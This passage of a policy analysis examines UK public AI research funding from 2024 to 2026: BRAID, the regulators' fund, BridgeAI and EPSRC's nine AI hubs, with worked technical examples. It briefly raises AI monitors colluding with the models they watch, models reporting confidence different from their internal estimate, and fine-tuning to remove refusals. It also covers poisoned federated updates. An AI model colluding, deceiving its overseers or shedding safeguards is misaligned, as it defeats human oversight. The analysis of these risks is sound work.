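Even if the directors are right about all of this, a developer can read their work, agree with it and carry on as before. Research in ethics tends to end in principles, which nobody has to follow unless a law, a contract or an employer requires it.

Tollon and Vallor supply much of the evidence for this objection themselves. More than 80 sets of guidelines on responsible AI existed by 2019. Microsoft later laid off its ethics and society team (though it kept an Office of Responsible AI), Meta broke up its responsible AI team, and in February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Tollon and Vallor conclude that good intentions are not enough. They say a team's ethical concerns won't stop a harmful release if its manager can win promotion only by rushing the product to market.

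BRAID has worked inside organisations that use AI. In UKRI's *BRAID Scoping to Embed Responsible AI in Context*, AHRC said that responsible AI required "more than top-down principles" and asked for evidence from real settings. The later demonstrator call excluded mostly theoretical projects. The best example of changed practice so far is FRAIM's work with Sheffield City Council and the British Library. A council can enforce a policy on its staff through managers and disciplinary rules, which gives the policy more force than principles on a website.

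This answer is reasonable for the use of AI in a library or a council, but weak for the companies that build the models. Sheffield can decide what its staff type into a chatbot and, to some extent, which chatbot to buy, but it has no influence on how the developer trains the model or which tests the model must pass before release. Only a very large customer or a government could impose such conditions. The fellowships in government departments may therefore matter more than the demonstrators if any of the fellows work on rules for developers.

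The West Midlands committee is an intermediate case. It advises a police force that both builds and uses its own tools, and it sees some of them before the force uses them. Even there, members could not be sure of finding out what happened next.

### The directors on existential risk

The stated aims of BRAID's ten scoping projects, first 17 fellowships and three demonstrators do not mention any severe risk from frontier AI. The closest is Alex Taylor's fellowship on red-teaming, a technique that frontier developers use heavily. But Tollon and Vallor describe the fellowship's purpose as moving the technique from a narrow focus on reducing harm towards asking "what other worlds are possible?" One theme of the demonstrator call mentioned threats to national and global security, but as problems that AI should help reduce.

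In their summit essay, the directors, Vallor and Luger, call AI safety "a vital and urgent priority". They write that "many human beings aren't safe from AI now", and object that the summit's focus on what they call the speculative, long-term horizon of frontier models left out systems already in use that officials considered low-risk.

In 2025, Tollon and Vallor similarly described artificial superintelligence that escapes human control as a "hypothetical prospect", and contrasted it with discrimination, fraud and deepfakes, which are already happening. They still counted both the people who work on superintelligence and the people who work on present harms as part of responsible AI, because both want to reduce harm. They also criticised the government for renaming AISI and narrowing its work to security, and suggested that this gives the two groups a reason to cooperate. *Bridging the Gap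 in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) recommends a similar approach called "critical bridging", in which the two groups work on problems they share.

Vallor has also said that AI poses a different kind of existential risk, according to the title of a 2024 Vox article. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares today's AI to a mirror. According to a description of the book by In Conversation: An OUP Podcast, she starts from the idea that language models can closely imitate the output of a mind that understands, without understanding anything. She fears that people will mistake the reflection for a mind, lose confidence in their own ability to think and choose, and hand those tasks over. The risk is to human self-government, which people could lose without any machine trying to take it. *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* (Lee, 2025) adds that Vallor sees many current systems as facing backwards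 because they reproduce patterns from the past.

That danger is worth taking seriously, but it does not replace the one the summit discussed, and both could be real. The summit essay also makes a factual error that affects its argument. Vallor and Luger define frontier AI as emerging and future systems "not yet in deployment", but the government's definition includes models already on sale. Testing whether such a model can help someone plan a cyberattack means testing an existing product, even if the attack itself is uncertain.

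Their question about whose values an AI system should follow is a good one, and alignment researchers need some answer to it. But it assumes that developers can reliably make a system follow anyone's values. If they can't, the system may not do what it should even when philosophers, artists and the public all agree on what that is.

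## What the white-paper response of February 2024 paid for

The second phase of BRAID was part of a funding package announced on 6 February 2024, the day DSIT published its response to the white-paper consultation. UKRI described the package as £100 million and the government as "over £100 million", but the two totals cover different lists of items.

### Two sums of £100 million

UKRI listed £80 million for the nine AI hubs, £9 million for research with the United States, £2 million for BRAID's scoping projects and £7.6 million for BRAID's second phase. That comes to £98.6 million.

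The UK government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, gives four amounts: £10 million to help regulators deal with AI, nearly £90 million for the hubs and the American partnership together, £2 million for BRAID's scoping projects, and £19 million for a business competition run by Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme. These total about £120 million, or £101 million without BridgeAI, which fits "over £100 million" better. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the same items that make up the £101 million.

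UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* describes the BridgeAI competition as part of the £100 million, but UKRI's main announcement leaves it out. Including it would raise the total to £117.6 million.

| Item | Amount | In UKRI's total | In the government's total | Place in DSIT's document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine AI hubs | £80 million | Yes | Yes | Support for the AI industry |
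| Research with the US | £9 million | Yes | Yes | International agreements |
| BRAID scoping projects | £2 million | Yes | Yes | Introduction to specific risks |
| BRAID second phase | £7.6 million | Yes | No | Introduction to specific risks |
| Regulators' fund | £10 million | No | Yes | Support for regulation |
| BridgeAI competition | £19 million | Unclear | Unclear | Support for regulation |

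The items total £127.6 million when each is counted once, and the hubs account for 63% of that. Adding the two headline figures gives about £200 million but counts £91 million twice.

The same press release mentions a third £100 million, the government's investment in AISI. This was separate money, but DSIT's executive summary makes it easier to confuse with the rest. The summary says that Britain is investing more in AI safety than any other country, and the next sentence announces the "over £100 million", which it says is for AI innovation and regulators' technical skills.

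### How much of it was new

UKRI had already promised the £19 million for BridgeAI in June 2023. The money came from the Technology Missions Fund, which DSIT describes as a previous commitment. The February 2024 announcement named the winners.

The £9 million for work with the United States came from the International Science Partnerships Fund, which DSIT had already set up. BRAID's scoping projects started in February 2024, the same month as the response, so AHRC must have run the competition for them earlier. EPSRC had also already chosen its nine hubs.

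The remaining items are the regulators' £10 million and BRAID's £7.6 million. DSIT calls the first a "new £10 million programme", and AHRC was "confirming" the second. Neither description shows that the Treasury provided extra money. PoliticsHome reported at the time that the government's £100 million was existing funding, which is probably true of most of it, so "new" here is best read as newly announced.

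### The regulators' fund

The white paper had left existing regulators to oversee AI, so its approach depended on whether they had the staff to do it. DSIT acknowledged that some were less prepared than others. It wanted the £10 million to pay for research and practical tools to address AI's risks and opportunities. The press release suggested new technical tools for examining AI systems.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", as Wired-Gov reported. The committee pointed out that an equal split between the 14 regulators whom ministers had asked for AI plans would give each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain, a calculation quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. What the money could buy is a more useful measure,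 because a regulator's costs don't depend on Microsoft's sales. Each share would be about £714,000, which would employ four or five specialists for two years if each cost £80,000 a year. That might be enough for a small regulator with one or two AI products to assess, but hardly for Ofcom.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the regulators' powers as well as their funding, calling the government's approach "all eyes, no hands" (Andrews, 2024, *UK DSIT lays out innovation-focused AI strategy*).

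The money was slow to appear. Officials were still designing the fund, according to a written answer to an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. They expected to launch it "this summer", apparently summer 2024, and to allocate the money over that financial year and the next. Labour won the general election that July. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the new government agreed to fund regulators' AI capabilities, but said departments would first assess what the regulators needed, ahead of that year's Spending Review.

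Grants for this purpose followed in September 2025, 19 months after the original announcement. They came from the AI Capability Fund of the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the Labour government had created to help new technologies reach the market faster. The fund is worth up to £3.6 million (Regulatory Innovation Office, 2025). The September announcements do not mention the £10 million, so the fund could be what remains of the earlier promise or a replacement for it. If it is the same money, regulators had received at most a little over a third of what ministers promised.

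The purpose had also changed, with several of the grants helping regulators to *use* AI. The energy regulator, Ofgem, is developing a tool to speed up delivery of up to £30 billion for infrastructure projects. The Civil Aviation Authority is using AI to analyse accident reports, and will try out AI assistants that could make new drone technologies easier to approve. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels as Tech Sec pitches* presented the spending as a way to reduce bureaucracy.

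Another £800,000 went to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom and three other regulators work together. DRCF (2025) says the grant will fund a digital library where businesses can find the rules that apply to them. Such a library is useful, but it does not help anyone examine an AI system.

Some of the projects are closer to the original idea. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is running a supervised trial, or "sandbox", for AI in nuclear installations, and the Information Commissioner's Office is preparing real-world tests of data protection technology. None of the projects the Regulatory Innovation Office lists under the fund concerns companies that build frontier models.

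### The partnership with the United States

EPSRC was to spend the £9 million on joint research by British and American teams. UKRI said the research would focus on "safer, responsible, and trustworthy AI as well as AI for scientific uses". It would examine new methods for developing and using AI responsibly, and the results would inform international governance and domestic policy.

The reference to scientific uses means that a project using AI to find new battery materials would qualify without having any safety aim. UKRI did not say how much of the money was for each kind of research. The government's press release left out the scientific uses and described the whole £9 million as funding for "safe, responsible, and trustworthy AI".

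The resulting awards are hard to trace. When UKRI announced the scheme, it named no projects, no American funding agency and no date for a call. BRAID's projects with American researchers belonged to a separate AHRC scheme. A partnership on "safer" AI could include work on frontier models, but without a list of grants there is no good reason to count any of the £9 million as funding for frontier safety.

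Britain and the United States cooperated on testing advanced models under a separate arrangement. DSIT's document says AISI had agreed a partnership with its American counterpart, but does not connect this with the £9 million.

### BridgeAI's competition for companies

Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme, which helps businesses adopt AI, held its Accelerating Trustworthy AI competition in two phases. UKRI wanted tools for assessing AI systems on qualities such as fairness, explainability, privacy and safety. In June 2023, 42 projects shared £2 million for feasibility studies, an average of about £48,000 each. In February 2024, 21 projects shared the £19 million, an average of about £900,000 each, to develop their ideas further. More than 116 businesses and research organisations took part in the second phase and also received training and expert advice.

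One of the winners, Aival, makes software that lets hospital staff check commercial radiology AI on their own premises. A product that reads scans well in the developer's trials may do worse with another hospital's scanners and patients. Suppose a company reports that its product finds 90% of lung nodules. A hospital could run the product on old scans for which it already knows the diagnosis. If 100 of those scans show a nodule and the product finds the nodule in only 78, the hospital has good reason not to rely on the company's figure. Independent checks like this are assurance in the strict sense, and they don't require the developer to reveal how the product works.

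Another winner, Algomo, set out to reduce hallucinations in customer service chatbots. A hallucination is a false statement stated as fact in a language model's output, such as a promise of a refund that the shop does not offer. This project is one of the closest to general-purpose AI, but the harm it addresses is limited to annoyed customers or unexpected bills.

Judging by the titles of the 21 projects, about six are tools for checking, documenting or monitoring AI systems. They include a "bill of materials" for AI, presumably a list of a system's components, and a monitoring service from Newton's Tree. Most of the others are AI products for a particular trade, such as an assistant for interior designers, a platform for asset managers and a recommender system for saving energy. A few titles, such as "Thema AI", are too vague to tell what the project is.

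Making AI trustworthy was therefore hard to separate from helping a company develop its product. Robok won its BridgeAI grant for a project on efficiency, transparency and safety in logistics. It later won support in a separate scheme for SeeGul, a tool for finding bottlenecks in warehouses, according to the UK government's *AI to reduce train delays, speed up NHS prescriptions and train construction*. UKRI was open about this commercial purpose, saying the funding would speed up the deployment of AI and "drive productivity", and businesses are more likely to buy a product they trust.

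### A promise to connect regulators with researchers

DSIT's document also includes a "new commitment" by UKRI, with no sum attached, to improve the links between regulators and the people and projects UKRI funds. DSIT named RAi UK, the TAS hub, the Alan Turing Institute and UKRI's centres for training PhD students in AI.

This was a sensible and potentially cheap idea. A regulator that could not afford its own verification specialist might borrow one from a university for a few months. But the document set no target, budget or deadline, and its list of next steps for 2024 leaves out the promise, though it includes the £10 million fund. The TAS hub was also an odd example, since it presented the programme's results the following month.

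There is little evidence that the promise changed anything. RAi UK did pay for work on AI regulation, which the University of Southampton mentions among the programme's first seven accelerator projects, but the call for those projects closed in September 2023, before the promise was made. Researchers in the UKRI programmes have continued to advise public bodies, as many of them did before. To show that it kept its word, UKRI would have to point to secondments, shared projects or regular meetings with regulators that began after February 2024. In January 2026 the Technology Secretary again wrote to regulators, 19 of them this time, to ask for their plans for enabling safe innovation in AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

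### Where the document put the money

The position of each sum in DSIT's document gives some idea of what officials thought it was for. BridgeAI appears in a list of ways to support regulation, although the money went to companies that sell AI. The hubs, the largest item in the package, come just after that list, in a paragraph about an "ecosystem that champions the industry" that also covers supercomputers and Microsoft's plans for British data centres. DSIT did not present the hubs as a response to any risk.

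BRAID is the only item from the February package in the part of the document on specific risks. DSIT introduces it as an addition to the work on societal harms, misuse and autonomy that the following pages describe. Those pages contain 22 paragraphs on societal harms, nine on misuse and two on autonomy. The comparison is a little unfair to DSIT, because it discusses new legal duties for developers of highly capable models at length in a later chapter.

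DSIT announces no university research in the paragraphs on misuse either. To deal with AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, it relies on the national biological security strategy, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and guidelines from the National Cyber Security Centre.

On autonomy, DSIT relies on the proposed duties and on AISI's testing, which had already begun. AISI was also to do research, including exploratory safety research that companies might neglect. The document addresses loss of control, and its executive summary lists AI alignment among "the most pressing risks of tomorrow", but it assigns the work to AISI, a government institute, and announces no grant for universities to share in it.

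Four days earlier, a House of Lords committee had pressed ministers in the other direction, urging them not to get caught up in "improbable" risks and to act on cyberattacks, disinformation and copyright, as Andrews reported. But DSIT also said that AISI would not try to declare any AI system "safe", because it was not clear that existing techniques could justify that claim. Developing better techniques is the kind of long-term research that universities do, and no item in the £127.6 million was specifically for it.

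## The nine AI research hubs

The nine AI hubs account for £80 million, the largest item in the February 2024 package. Each is a group of universities that works on one area of AI for five years, with companies and public bodies as partners. Three hubs study the mathematics behind AI. The other six develop AI for science, engineering and messy real-world data, such as hospital records.

### Planned before the white paper

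Long before the government announced the funding, EPSRC promised "up to eight hubs (£80 million)" across foundational AI, real data and several areas of application in its September 2022 delivery plan (EPSRC, 2022). The number of hubs later rose to nine, with the same total funding.

EPSRC (2022) gave the timetable in slides for a town-hall event that December. Both calls for bids opened on 22 November 2022, eight days before the release of ChatGPT. Outline bids were due on 9 February 2023 and full bids on 8 June. The white paper on AI regulation came out between those deadlines, too late to affect a bid's central idea, because EPSRC did not let teams change their vision or core leaders after the outline stage. The AI Safety Summit took place nine months after the outline deadline.

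Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in UKRI's announcement that the investment was "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach to AI". The grants had to start by 1 February 2024, five days before the government published its response to the white-paper consultation. The dates don't quite rule out his claim, because the government had already used the phrase "pro-innovation approach" in a policy paper of July 2022. But that paper was about regulation, and EPSRC tied its plan to the government's strategies for innovation and national security.

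The hubs' only connection to the response is that ministers announced them on the same day. Nobody designed them to address the risks the response describes.

### What EPSRC asked for on safety

EPSRC offered up to £20 million for up to three hubs in UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* call. The call set no priorities beyond work on the theory of AI, including the "how" and "why" of modern systems. One of its six illustrative topics was "vulnerabilities (for example, interpretability, verifiability, robustness)". Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, verifiability means being able to prove things about it, and robustness means that it keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. All three matter to frontier safety. A hub on the inner workings of large language models would have fitted well within the call, but EPSRC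 stressed at the town hall that such topics were "examples (but not steers!)".

The call for the other six hubs, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, offered up to £60 million. Teams working on real data had to choose from four areas: measuring uncertainty, real-time data, complex data, and hybrid AI. Teams in science and engineering could choose their own field, such as chemistry, materials or physics, and the call did not list safety among its example fields or the four real-data areas.

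Both calls have the same passage on responsible innovation, which required hubs to keep thinking about the social and ethical effects of their research and said that "aspects of bias, privacy, security and ethics should be considered where appropriate". Both also required "trusted research", which means protecting British research when it involves foreign partners and is separate from trustworthy AI. EPSRC linked this requirement to the National Security and Investment Act. The background notes list safety as one of eight qualities that EPSRC would like digital technologies to have.

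No criterion for judging bids in either call mentions safety. For the six applied hubs, EPSRC made environmental sustainability part of a "primary" criterion. Every hub had to pay for at least one post responsible for equality and diversity.

The reason is that EPSRC left research on responsible and trustworthy AI to other programmes. Its slides show "Trustworthy, Responsible AI" as a separate investment, which became RAi UK, next to the AHRC programme that became BRAID. EPSRC still told all the hubs to keep a focus on responsible and trustworthy development. Dividing the work this way is sensible if the other programmes cover all of it, but RAi UK put most of the money it distributed into medicine, law, auditing and policing, so neither programme covered severe risks from frontier AI.

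### The bids that did not win

Nine of the 31 bids that passed the outline stage won funding. The figure of 31 comes from PSDI, a data service for the physical sciences that invited all the teams to a meeting in May 2023. Twelve of the bids were in science and engineering and eight in foundations, which leaves 11 for real data.

*Mathematical and Computational Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (EPSRC, 2023) summarises the eight foundations bids. Two of the five losing bids were at least as close to AI safety as the three winners.

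Mihaela van der Schaar at the University of Cambridge led a bid called MOSAIC, on the mathematics of stable and trustworthy AI. A change too small to see can make a model classify a picture of a chair as a toaster. Engineers patch such weaknesses one at a time, and attackers then find new ones. The team aimed to prove the conditions under which a whole class of AI tools must be vulnerable to attack. Such a proof would save engineers a lot of effort on defences that cannot work.

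Michael Wooldridge at the University of Oxford led a bid on "decentralized AI", in which many AI systems with their own goals interact. His team asked how to give provable guarantees about the result and how to stop the systems from tacitly colluding. This was a fairly academic question in 2023, but it is more pressing now that companies run AI agents in large teams and use some models to monitor others, because a monitor is useless if it colludes with the model it is watching.

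A third losing bid, from Richard Samworth at Cambridge, included the long-term goal of explaining why large language models sometimes work so well and sometimes fail.

This does not show that EPSRC avoided safety. Reviewers scored the bids on quality, partnerships and fit to the call, and the winners may simply have been better. The losing bids might not have passed the test for frontier safety. MOSAIC's examples were misread images and faulty MRI reconstructions, not weapons or loss of control. Still, the call attracted people who wanted to work on related problems, perhaps partly because it mentioned interpretability, verifiability and robustness.

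### Who leads what

| Hub | Lead | Award at full cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbAI | Paul Fearnhead, Lancaster | Over £9 million | AI that measures its own uncertainty |
| Erlangen | Michael Bronstein, Oxford | £10 million | Geometry, topology and probability as a basis for AI |
| INFORMED-AI | Sidharth Jaggi, Bristol | £7.5–10 million | Theory of systems made up of many AI agents |
| AI4CI | Seth Bullock, Bristol | £12 million | Collective intelligence from live data |
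| CHAI | Sotirios Tsaftaris, Edinburgh | Up to £12 million | Cause and effect in healthcare |
| APRIL | Themis Prodromakis, Edinburgh | Up to £12 million | Faster design of electronics |
| AIchemy | Andrew Cooper, Liverpool, and Kim Jelfs, Imperial | £12 million | Faster discovery in chemistry |
| Generative Models | David Barber, University College London (UCL) | Up to £12 million | More reliable and customisable generative AI |
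| National Edge AI | Rajiv Ranjan, Newcastle | Up to £12 million | AI on local devices that withstands cyberattack |

The exact figures come from Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub*, Durham University (2024) for Erlangen, *Funding award (£12m EPSRC AI Hub – AI4CI)* (2024), and the university consortium SES for AIchemy. The other figures are the limits EPSRC set in the calls.

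All four known awards exceed the most EPSRC would pay, which was £8 million for a foundations hub and £9.6 million for an applied one. The awards must therefore be full costs, of which EPSRC pays 80%. The £80 million is EPSRC's share of a total of about £100 million. The total would have been £102 million if every hub had received the maximum, so nearly all must have come close to it. EPSRC pays an average of about £8.9 million per hub, two and a half times the size of a Keystone grant.

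Imperial College London takes part in seven of the nine hubs, according to the partners listed in Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*, so the money is less spread out than it would appear from the nine leaders alone.

### ProbAI and the calibration of uncertainty

In its bid, the ProbAI team listed "poor uncertainty quantification" and "overly confident predictions" among AI's current weaknesses. Most models can attach a probability to an answer, but that probability may be wrong even when the answer is right.

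A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For every level of confidence *p*,

P(the answer is correct, given that the stated confidence is *p*) = *p*.

In an invented example, three models read the same 1,000 medical scans, and each gets 800 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% on 500 scans, 70% on 500 | 450 and 350 | 0 | 0.150 |
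| Overconfident | 99% on 500 scans, 90% on 500 | 450 and 350 | 0.145 | 0.174 |
| Uninformative | 80% on all 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0.160 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the overconfident model it is ½ × (0.99 − 0.90) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.145. A test that counted only correct answers would give all three models the same score.

The difference matters when someone acts on a model's confidence. Suppose a doctor checks every scan for which the model's confidence is below 95%. With the overconfident model, 500 scans go unchecked. Its confidence on those scans is 99%, so the hospital expects five mistakes, but there are 50. The calibrated model's confidence never reaches 95%, so the doctor has to check all 1,000 scans, which is tedious but safe.

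Calibration alone isn't enough. The uninformative model's 80% is accurate on average but doesn't help the doctor decide which scans to check first. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and uninformative confidence. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. An engineer converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant chosen using separate test data, and converts back. Dividing by 2.2 turns the overconfident model's 99% into 89% and its 90% into 73%, close to the true rates of 90% and 70%. But the constant works only for data similar to the test data. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the model's confidence may be wrong again, with no sign of the error in its output.

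ProbAI's approach is to build the uncertainty into the model from the start. Ordinary training finds one set of values for a model's parameters, the numbers it learns. A Bayesian method instead considers all the sets that fit the data and averages their predictions:

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ P(*y* | *x*, *θ*) P(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*

Here *y* is the answer, *x* the new case, *D* the training data and *θ* a set of parameters. If three equally plausible sets put the chance of a tumour at 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75%, and their disagreement is a sign that the case is unlike those in the training data. Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a model with billions of parameters, and the ProbAI team says that researchers often take shortcuts. Much of the hub's mathematics is about approximating it properly with a reasonable amount of computing.

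The team also wants to account for the uncertainty in one model's output when that output becomes another model's input. PROBabLE Futures studies the same problem in policing.

Well-calibrated probabilities from frontier models would help people decide when a person should check the models' work. They would help less against deception, because a model can have an accurate internal estimate and report something else. Checking calibration also requires many past outcomes, which don't exist for AI catastrophes.

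*ProbAI* (2024) mentions that governments and businesses need to understand and convey the uncertainty in their AI systems, but Lancaster University's examples of applications are weather forecasting, cyber security, healthcare and infrastructure planning. There seems to be demand for such applications. The ProbAI Hub's *ProbAI Winter Newsletter 2025* (2025) describes an environmental science event, held with the Natural Environment Research Council, that was popular enough for the organisers to stream it online. ProbAI's main aim is to improve AI, in large part by making it more reliable.

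### Erlangen: symmetry and shape

The Erlangen hub takes its name from a programme that the mathematician Felix Klein published in 1872. Several kinds of geometry were then in use, with no obvious connection between them. Klein proposed to define each by its symmetries, the changes that preserve its important properties. Moving or rotating a triangle, for example, doesn't alter its angles. Michael Bronstein and his colleagues hope a similar idea will bring order to AI, where engineers have many successful designs but little theory to connect them.

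A model *f* is *invariant* to a change *g* if *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*), meaning that the change to the input *x* doesn't affect the output. A slide of tissue shows the same disease whichever way up it is, but an ordinary network may give different answers when the slide is rotated. If the network puts the chance of cancer at 90%, 60%, 70% and 60% for the four quarter-turns of one slide, averaging them gives 70% whichever of the four ways the technician loaded it. Designers can also build the symmetry into the network, which then needs fewer training examples because it doesn't have to learn each orientation separately.

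Networks have symmetries of their own. If someone reorders the ten neurons in a layer and moves their connections with them, the network still computes the same thing. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Two networks can therefore have weights that look completely different and still behave identically, and anyone comparing them has to allow for this.

The hub's other main tool is topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in a shape. For example, healthy patients in a data set might form a tight cluster within 1 unit of the centre of a graph, with sick patients in a ring around them at a distance of 2. No straight line separates the two groups, but a network can compute *x*² + *y*², which is at most 1 for the healthy patients and 4 for the sick. A cut at 2.5 then separates them. Topological methods can detect the ring and its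 hole without a picture, even in data with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can apply these methods after each layer of the network to find where it separated the groups.

The part of the hub's work closest to interpretability is the team's proposal, made in the bid, to use geometry and topology to learn when and how machine learning models "work and fail". Anthea Monod, one of the hub's researchers, said in Imperial College London's *New AI hub aims to unravel the fundamental mathematics behind AI* that when the next big advance comes, the hub's framework should provide "a basis to understand what it's doing".

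The bid also promised "safer" models, and Durham University describes "reliable and safe" ones, but neither specifies which dangers the models would be safe from. The mathematics could be applied to severe risks with some work. For example, a language model that refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent should also refuse in Welsh, which is a kind of invariance. However, rewordings are harder to treat mathematically than rotations. Four quarter-turns return a slide to its starting position, but a series of small rewordings can turn a dangerous question into a harmless one, and it is hard to say at which step the right answer changed.

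### Generative models

The UCL hub is the only one devoted to the technology behind frontier AI. A generative model learns the probability of whole texts, images or molecules, and then produces new ones. A language model does this one piece at a time:

P(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the words so far. Basic training raises the probability of text that resembles the training data. It has no separate term for truth, so a common mistake can get a higher probability than an uncommon fact.

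David Barber's team wants to make such models "more customisable, reliable and trustworthy", in the words of the Erlangen AI Hub. One standard way to adapt a model is to reweight what it would have produced anyway. If *c* is a requirement, such as medical accuracy, then

P(*x* | *c*) is proportional to P(*x*) × P(*c* | *x*).

Suppose a model would give one of three replies to a patient's question, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A separate checker estimates that these replies have a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of being accurate. Multiplying each reply's two probabilities gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18. Rescaled to add up to one, these become the new probabilities of 12%, 44% and 44%. This raises the chance that the patient gets an accurate reply from 41% to 67% without retraining the model.

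If "accurate" is replaced by "harmless", this becomes a simple alignment method. Its weakness, well known to alignment researchers, is that the result is only as good as the checker, and a reply that the checker wrongly rates as harmless becomes more likely to be chosen.

The tools a hospital uses to adapt an open model to its patients also let other people train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A hub on customisable models would be a natural place to study how to prevent this misuse while still allowing useful adaptation.

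EPSRC funded the hub for a different purpose, however. UKRI's announcement describes the hub's tools as a way for industry, science and government to build "responsible generative models to benefit the economy and society". The subject suits frontier safety, but the stated aim is useful and dependable products. With eight universities and up to £12 million, the hub could start work on the misuse of adapted models more easily than any of the other eight hubs.

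### Edge AI under attack

Edge AI runs near the source of its data, on a camera, a car or a factory sensor, instead of sending everything to a distant data centre. This saves time and can protect privacy, but it also puts the equipment in streets and fields where attackers can reach it. Rajiv Ranjan at Newcastle leads 12 universities in studying how such attacks affect the quality of the data and of the learning that depends on them.

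For example, five sensors on a wind turbine might report temperatures of 20, 21, 20, 22 and 21 degrees, which average 20.8. If an attacker makes the last sensor report 90, the average jumps to 34.6, and the control system may shut down a healthy turbine. The median, the middle value when the readings are put in order, is still 21. But an attacker who controls three of the five sensors can set the median too.

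The same arithmetic applies to training. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages them. One hijacked device can ruin the shared model by sending an extreme change, so the server needs a more robust method than a plain average, such as a median. But a median does little against a clever attacker who sends changes that look ordinary but teach the model one hidden mistake, such as ignoring a particular vehicle.

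UKRI introduced the Edge AI hub as work on "combating cyber threats". The hub studies attacks on AI systems, usually small ones, whereas the government's concern about AI and cyberattacks includes the misuse cases that DSIT described in February 2024, in which attackers use a powerful AI system to cause harm. The hub's research has real value for power grids and transport. Some of it would carry over to frontier models, whose developers also have to worry about poisoned training data, but the hub's stated aim is to keep local devices working.

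### Many agents, and the remaining hubs

INFORMED-AI uses information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey, to study what happens when large numbers of AI agents act at once. EPSRC's summary of the bid gives self-driving cars, smart homes and stock-trading programs as examples.

Suppose 1,000 cars can each take one of two roads. With *n* cars on it, road A takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes and road B takes 11 + *n*/50. Both are empty at first, so every car's navigation system picks A, which is a minute faster, and the journey takes 30 minutes. When the systems detect the delay, they all switch to B, which then takes 31 minutes. If 525 cars had taken A and 475 had taken B, every journey would have taken 20.5 minutes. Each system's advice was reasonable given the information it had, so testing the systems individually would not have revealed a fault.

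The hub looks for mathematical limits on how well such systems can learn and coordinate, and for algorithms that approach those limits. Similar failures could occur among AI agents built on frontier models, with worse results. But the hub's work is on the resilience of infrastructure, and the team set out to study systems "composed of relatively simple agents", such as route planners, rather than general-purpose agents that can plan, persuade or deceive.

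The other Bristol hub, AI4CI, takes a more practical approach to groups. It uses live data to help individuals and national agencies make decisions about pandemics, cities, finance, healthcare and the environment. It started with more than 40 partners across all four UK nations. One of its themes is financial stability, so it aims partly to prevent harm, though not harm from frontier AI.

CHAI, at Edinburgh, works on domain trustworthiness in medicine, where a mistake could kill people. It is developing AI methods that distinguish causation from correlation and can explain their recommendations. This addresses a serious weakness of medical AI, because patterns in hospital records can be misleading about which treatments work. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients. Of 100 severe cases, 80 receive it and half of those survive, compared with 40% of the other 20. Of 100 mild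 cases, 20 receive it and 95% of those survive, compared with 90% of the other 80. The drug helps both groups, yet overall only 59 of the 100 treated patients survive, compared with 80 of the 100 untreated. A model that used only those totals would advise against the drug.

The last two hubs have no safety aim. APRIL, also at Edinburgh, is building AI tools to speed up the design of electronics, from new materials to complete microchips. If it succeeds, chips will be cheaper and use less power, which would benefit the economy and make it cheaper to build more AI.

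AIchemy aims to speed up chemistry with "closed-loop" laboratories, in which an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the AI system uses the result to propose the next one. The government that announced the hub also cited the use of a drug-discovery model to design harmful compounds as an example of misuse. The hub's published aims do not mention this danger. EPSRC's rules on responsible innovation require the team to consider it, but that is a much weaker safeguard than a project to prevent it.

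### Past the halfway point

The Erlangen hub's grant runs to 31 January 2029, according to the University of Oxford's *Erlangen AI Hub*. All nine hubs have the same five-year term and passed its halfway point in August 2026.

Each foundations hub has to report twice a year on its finances and other performance measures, and EPSRC can suspend a grant if a report is late or poor. EPSRC has also ruled out extensions except in special circumstances. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*, last updated on 12 November 2026, mentions no mid-term review and no further funding for the hubs. It still describes what they "will" explore, in nearly the same words as the 2024 announcement.

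The hubs' own publicity is more positive. Erlangen AI Hub's *Exponential rise of the AI hub powered by mathematics*, written in the hub's second year, describes it as one of Britain's foremost. The article also gives the funding for the nine hubs as £100 million, which is either their full cost or a mistake based on UKRI's headline. The next large sum for university AI research, £60 million, went to laboratories led by Oxford and UCL rather than to the hubs (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*).

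A hub could start work on severe risks without a new grant. EPSRC expects all nine hubs to move effort to new problems as they arise, and each of the six applied hubs could request up to £1 million in flexible funding for purposes that include responding to new priorities. That would pay for several researchers until 2029 in a team that already works on generative models or the behaviour of many agents.

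## How much of the money went to frontier safety

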